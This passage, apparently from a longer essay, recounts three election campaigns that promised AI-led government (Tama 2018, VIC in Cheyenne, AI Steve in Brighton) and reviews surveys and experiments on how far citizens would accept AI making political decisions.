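Three men have run for office on a promise to let AI do much of the job. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda stood for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with posters that showed a robot. He proposed using AI to analyse residents' petitions and work out the good and bad effects of policies. He came last of three candidates, but won 4,013 votes, about 9% of the total. His candidacy raised no legal difficulty because Matsuda himself was the candidate, and Japanese law lets citizens aged 25 or over stand for mayor.

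In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make all the mayor's decisions. He built the chatbot, called VIC ("Virtual Integrated Citizen"), with OpenAI's technology. VIC would read the documents for each council meeting and decide how to vote, and Miller would be its "meat puppet", attending the meetings and signing the papers. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified elector, meaning a real person who is entitled to vote, can run for office. Local officials accepted the application with Miller, who met that condition, as the candidate. He received 327 of about 11,000 votes in the August primary.

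In Britain's general election that July, the businessman Steve Endacott campaigned in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could discuss policy at any hour with an AI version of him, which would turn their ideas into proposals. A panel of local people would score these, and Endacott promised to follow the majority in parliament even if he disagreed. The Electoral Commission explained that if AI Steve won, Endacott himself would be the member of parliament. He came last with 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total.

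The three campaigns would have given AI different amounts of power. Matsuda's system would mainly have informed a mayor. Endacott's would have collected and organised opinions, like the citizens' bots that Hidalgo proposes. However, a few hundred active panel members could have decided how a constituency of tens of thousands was represented. VIC was the closest to Lechterman's algocrat, since it would have used its own judgement about what was good for Cheyenne.

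None of these promises would have been legally binding. Once elected, Endacott could have ignored his panel and Miller could have overruled VIC at any time. Voters could not elect a machine, so they would have had to trust the person they elected to obey it. If VIC had made a terrible decision, Miller would still have been responsible, because he would have signed it as mayor.

Miller's campaign also showed that a politician who governs through a chatbot depends on the company that supplies it, which the eligibility rules do not address. OpenAI removed his chatbot during the campaign because its policies forbade political campaigning with its tools. If OpenAI had done this after a victory, it would have interrupted the government of a Wyoming city without breaking any election law. The company could also have changed how VIC made decisions by updating the model, and Miller might not have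 noticed. A city could reduce this risk by running a model on its own computers, but somebody would still have to choose the model and decide when to replace it.

The results are weak evidence about what voters think of AI. All three men were outsiders, and unknown independents usually lose regardless of what they promise. Matsuda's 9% is respectable for such a candidate, and Endacott ran in a constituency that the Green Party had held for 14 years. AI was also much weaker than it is now, particularly in 2018.

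### Which obstacle stopped each case

| Case | Announced role | Who held the power, or would have | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | Decide all public tenders | Rama and the officials who award contracts | Legal |
| Emirati cabinet adviser | Analyse decisions and advise | The rulers and their ministers | Institutional |
| Tama | Help a mayor to judge policies | Matsuda | Voters |
| VIC | Make all of a mayor's decisions | Miller | Legal for VIC, voters for Miller |
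| AI Steve | Turn local opinions into policies | Endacott | Legal for the AI, voters for Endacott |

Diella is the hardest case to classify. The constitution kept it from becoming a minister in the legal sense, and Rama lacked the votes to change that. But even with the right powers, the system would still have failed to make tenders free of corruption if people could rig the criteria. In that case, the obstacle to Rama's actual goal is institutional, and an amendment that let software into the cabinet would not remove it.

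Voters made a political choice when they rejected the three candidates. They were free to elect a politician who would follow a machine, and most preferred somebody else. The next election could reverse that choice without any change in the technology, the law or how a city organises its work, so the rejection does not fit any of the three kinds of obstacle.

The constitution, the rulers or the voters stopped each of these systems before anyone could find out how well it would do the job. So although epistemic obstacles did not decide the outcome in any of these cases, the cases are not evidence that AI could have done the jobs well.

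## What citizens say they would accept

The AI candidates in Tama, Cheyenne and Brighton won between 0.3% and 9% of the vote, and Gudiño-Rosero notes that support for Tama's "AI mayor" fell in later elections. In surveys, however, between a quarter and a half of Europeans have said they would let AI do some of the work of politicians, though the share depends heavily on the question.

### One university, three questions

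The best-known figures come from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, which ran online surveys in 2019, 2020 and 2021 and changed the question each time.

*European Tech Insights 2019* asked 2,576 adults in eight countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were in favour overall, and 31% in both Germany and Britain. For the Netherlands, the report's chart shows 43%, but its text gives one in three. The eight national figures average 29%, so the 25% for Europe as a whole probably includes people who gave no answer. With about 300 people per country, each national figure could easily be wrong by five or six percentage points.

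A year later, for *European Tech Insights 2020*, the centre asked about "digital avatars". These would read people's emails, browsing history and social networks to work out their views, then vote on their behalf in parliament in place of politicians. 23% of Europeans found this exciting, compared with 61% of Chinese respondents.

A well-known result comes from *European Tech Insights 2021*, which asked 2,769 people in nine European countries, China and the United States whether they would like to have fewer politicians in parliament and let an algorithm fill the empty seats. The algorithm would draw on the respondent's personal data to "maximise your interests". In Europe, 51% were in favour, and support ranged from 31% in Britain to 66% in Spain. Support was 75% in China and 40% in the United States. The Chinese figure is hard to compare with the others because Chinese citizens do not directly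 elect their national legislature.

The European majority is fragile. Only 16% were strongly in favour, and the published results include no "don't know" answers. The 51% is also an average that counts Estonia as much as Germany. Weighting countries by population lowers support to just under 50%.

The two questions describe very different things, so their results do not show that support doubled in a year. One describes an AI that reads people's emails, and the other describes fewer politicians and an algorithm that serves the respondent. People can also favour a proposal without finding it exciting.

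The promise to "maximise your interests" hides the political part of the decision. A night worker and a subway rider could both say yes, each expecting the algorithm to choose the toll that suits her. It could not satisfy both, but nothing in the question prompted them to consider that.

### Trust in machines or anger at politicians

A person who says yes to such a question might trust AI, or might just want fewer politicians. The centre's staff leaned towards the second explanation. In IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, the centre's director, Diego Rubio, said the 2019 result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. That headline overstates the finding, since the question did not ask anyone to choose between AI and politicians. Oscar Jonsson, the centre's academic director, attributed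 the 2021 result to a long decline in people's belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

Other answers in the 2021 survey fit this reading. Although 51% of Europeans would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, only 30% would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments, and 25% on a mortgage application. People who trusted AI to help run the country would presumably also trust it with a benefit claim. Europeans ranked ending corruption first among the things that would most improve their belief in democracy.

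Anger does not seem to be the main cause of support for AI, because the people who trust their government least are not the keenest on it. For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about both trust and AI in November 2024. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also slightly more willing to let "AI or robots" take decisions in place of politicians. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of trust went with a rise of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. In Britain, trust in government made no clear difference to support for replacing politicians.

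Attitudes to AI itself predicted support better. In both countries, people were more supportive if they thought AI had many benefits or knew how it could help them, and less supportive if they were afraid of it. König, Wenzelburger's co-author, also found that populists appear to oppose AI in political decision-making, although they are usually among the angriest at politicians.

Anger might still matter if it is aimed at one party. *Ad Machina* proposes that people prefer politicians from their own party to AI, but prefer AI to politicians from an opposing party. Support for AI would then depend partly on who won the last election, and averaging over all voters would hide the effect.

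The context of a question can also affect people's answers. *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making makes the use of AI seem less problematic*, a University of Exeter paper, reports that people judged AI in public-sector hiring more favourably if they had first thought about the failings of human decision-makers. A pollster might therefore find more support for AI by asking about corrupt politicians first.

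On balance, the anger explanation has less support than its popularity suggests. The IE surveys cannot settle this, because the centre did not publish a comparison of answers from people who trusted politicians and people who did not.

### Who drafts and who signs

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by giving people different descriptions of the same decision. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, did this with the EU's annual budget. In April 2019 they randomly assigned 572 members of a German online panel to read one of three accounts of how the EU might set it:

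- **Politicians (182 people):** the European Commission drafts the budget, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament debate, negotiate and adapt it.
- **AI (204 people):** an AI system calculates the "optimal" budget from all available data, auditors check the model, and two members of the Commission sign the result.
- **Both (186 people):** the AI system calculates a budget, which the politicians then debate, negotiate and adapt.

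Participants all saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the procedure differed. They then rated the procedure and its results from 1 to 5. The last column gives the size of the difference between politicians and AI as *r*, where 0 means no difference. Researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 moderate.

| Average rating | Politicians | Both | AI | *r*, politicians against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
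| Citizens could take part | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| The budget would reach its goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 | 0.11 |
| I accept and agree with the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 | 0.15 |

AI came last on every measure, including the two about results, where Starke and Lünich had expected it to score higher than the politicians. The combined procedure did about as well as politicians alone, except that people thought it gave citizens less opportunity to take part (*r* = 0.13). People rated even the politicians poorly on participation, and they rated AI lower still.

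The differences are modest, and the sample was not representative. Participants were unpaid volunteers, and about three-fifths had been through higher education. The fieldwork also took place years before most people had used a language model.

Even in the AI condition, two commissioners still had to sign the budget, so the decision was not fully automated. People were comparing two of the four degrees of automation, a system that drafts and one that decides subject to approval. They seem to have cared whether a politician could rewrite the budget or only sign it. This is some evidence that the public would not consider a signature enough.

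Pickering and colleagues found a similar preference for AI as an assistant. They asked about AI helping members of parliament "to take better decisions" and about AI replacing them. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support in Britain was 2.12 for help and 1.40 for replacement, and in Japan it was 2.48 and 2.21. Nearly four in five British respondents rejected replacement outright, but almost half also rejected help. British graduates supported help more than non-graduates did and, once attitudes to AI were taken into account, supported replacement less.

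In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) asked how much weight AI should have in a decision alongside people. In three British studies, participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and to advise them rather than decide alone. They thought AI, like human experts, contributed more to good results than to participation or a fair process. They found it less suitable for ideologically charged decisions. Most people therefore seem to make roughly the same distinction as König and Wenzelburger, between using AI to reach agreed goals and using it to choose among disputed ones.

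Governments can make automated decisions more acceptable by explaining them. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision. People tended to see automated decisions as less fair than human ones, but reasons tailored to the individual case largely closed the gap. This is encouraging, provided the reasons match how the system reached its decision.

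### Support in 2025 and 2026

The Collective Intelligence Project repeatedly asks in its international Global Dialogues surveys whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports consistent results across three rounds between March and August 2025. Agnew, the project's research director, puts agreement at 37%. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38% for the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. The project found 36.6% agreement in the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

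Support has been flat, since samples of this size cannot reliably detect a change of one or two points. AI became much more capable over the same period. If people mainly doubted AI's competence, support should probably have risen, although many may not have noticed the progress or had any reason to connect it with politics.

There is no comparable series for the years before 2025. The IE surveys used different questions, so their figures of 25% in 2019, 51% in 2021 and later 37% do not show that support rose and then fell. Younger people were more supportive in the 2021 survey, and also when people in Britain and Japan were asked about replacing politicians. Support might grow as younger people replace older voters, unless they become warier with age.

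*2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025), from the same project, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes two separate results, with 58% trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusting elected officials to do so. If the second description is right, the share who trust their chatbot but not elected officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how many people trust both.

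Trusting a chatbot is also different from wanting it to govern. People can ignore a chatbot's advice or switch to another chatbot, but they cannot opt out of a government decision such as a toll. Trust in AI is also not always high. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) cites surveys in which most people did not trust AI to provide medical care or legal advice, and one in which people trusted AI about as much as politicians and advertising executives.

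### What public opinion can settle

Surveys are good evidence about whether a law could pass, at least where voters have influence and the constitution allows the change. In Britain, for example, an ordinary Act of Parliament could in theory let a machine hold office, but the British are among the most opposed to the idea.

Surveys are weaker evidence of whether people would obey. Participants in the budget experiment were less willing to accept the AI's decision, but saying so had no consequences for them. A driver who disapproves of a machine-set toll may still pay it to avoid a fine. A trial comparing payment rates and complaints under a board-set toll and a machine-set toll would be better evidence.

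Public opinion cannot establish that a system is competent. Starke and Lünich showed everyone the same budget, but people who thought AI had produced it were less confident that it would achieve its goals. Their confidence therefore depended on who they thought had made the decision. The public could also trust a bad system because its decisions are well explained.

A survey cannot make an AI system's rule legitimate. A respondent to the Global Dialogues question can agree that AI would decide better and still deny, as Estlund would, that this gives it any right to rule. Public consent matters to many accounts of legitimacy, but a few hundred people answering an unexpected question have not consented on behalf of a country. They have heard no opposing arguments, and their answers bind nobody. A referendum after a public debate would be much closer to consent.

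A government could more reasonably cite the experiments to support using AI to draft policies for politicians to decide on. But the people who accepted this arrangement had read that politicians would debate, negotiate and change the AI's draft budget, so their approval would not extend to a cabinet that had ten minutes to read a draft.
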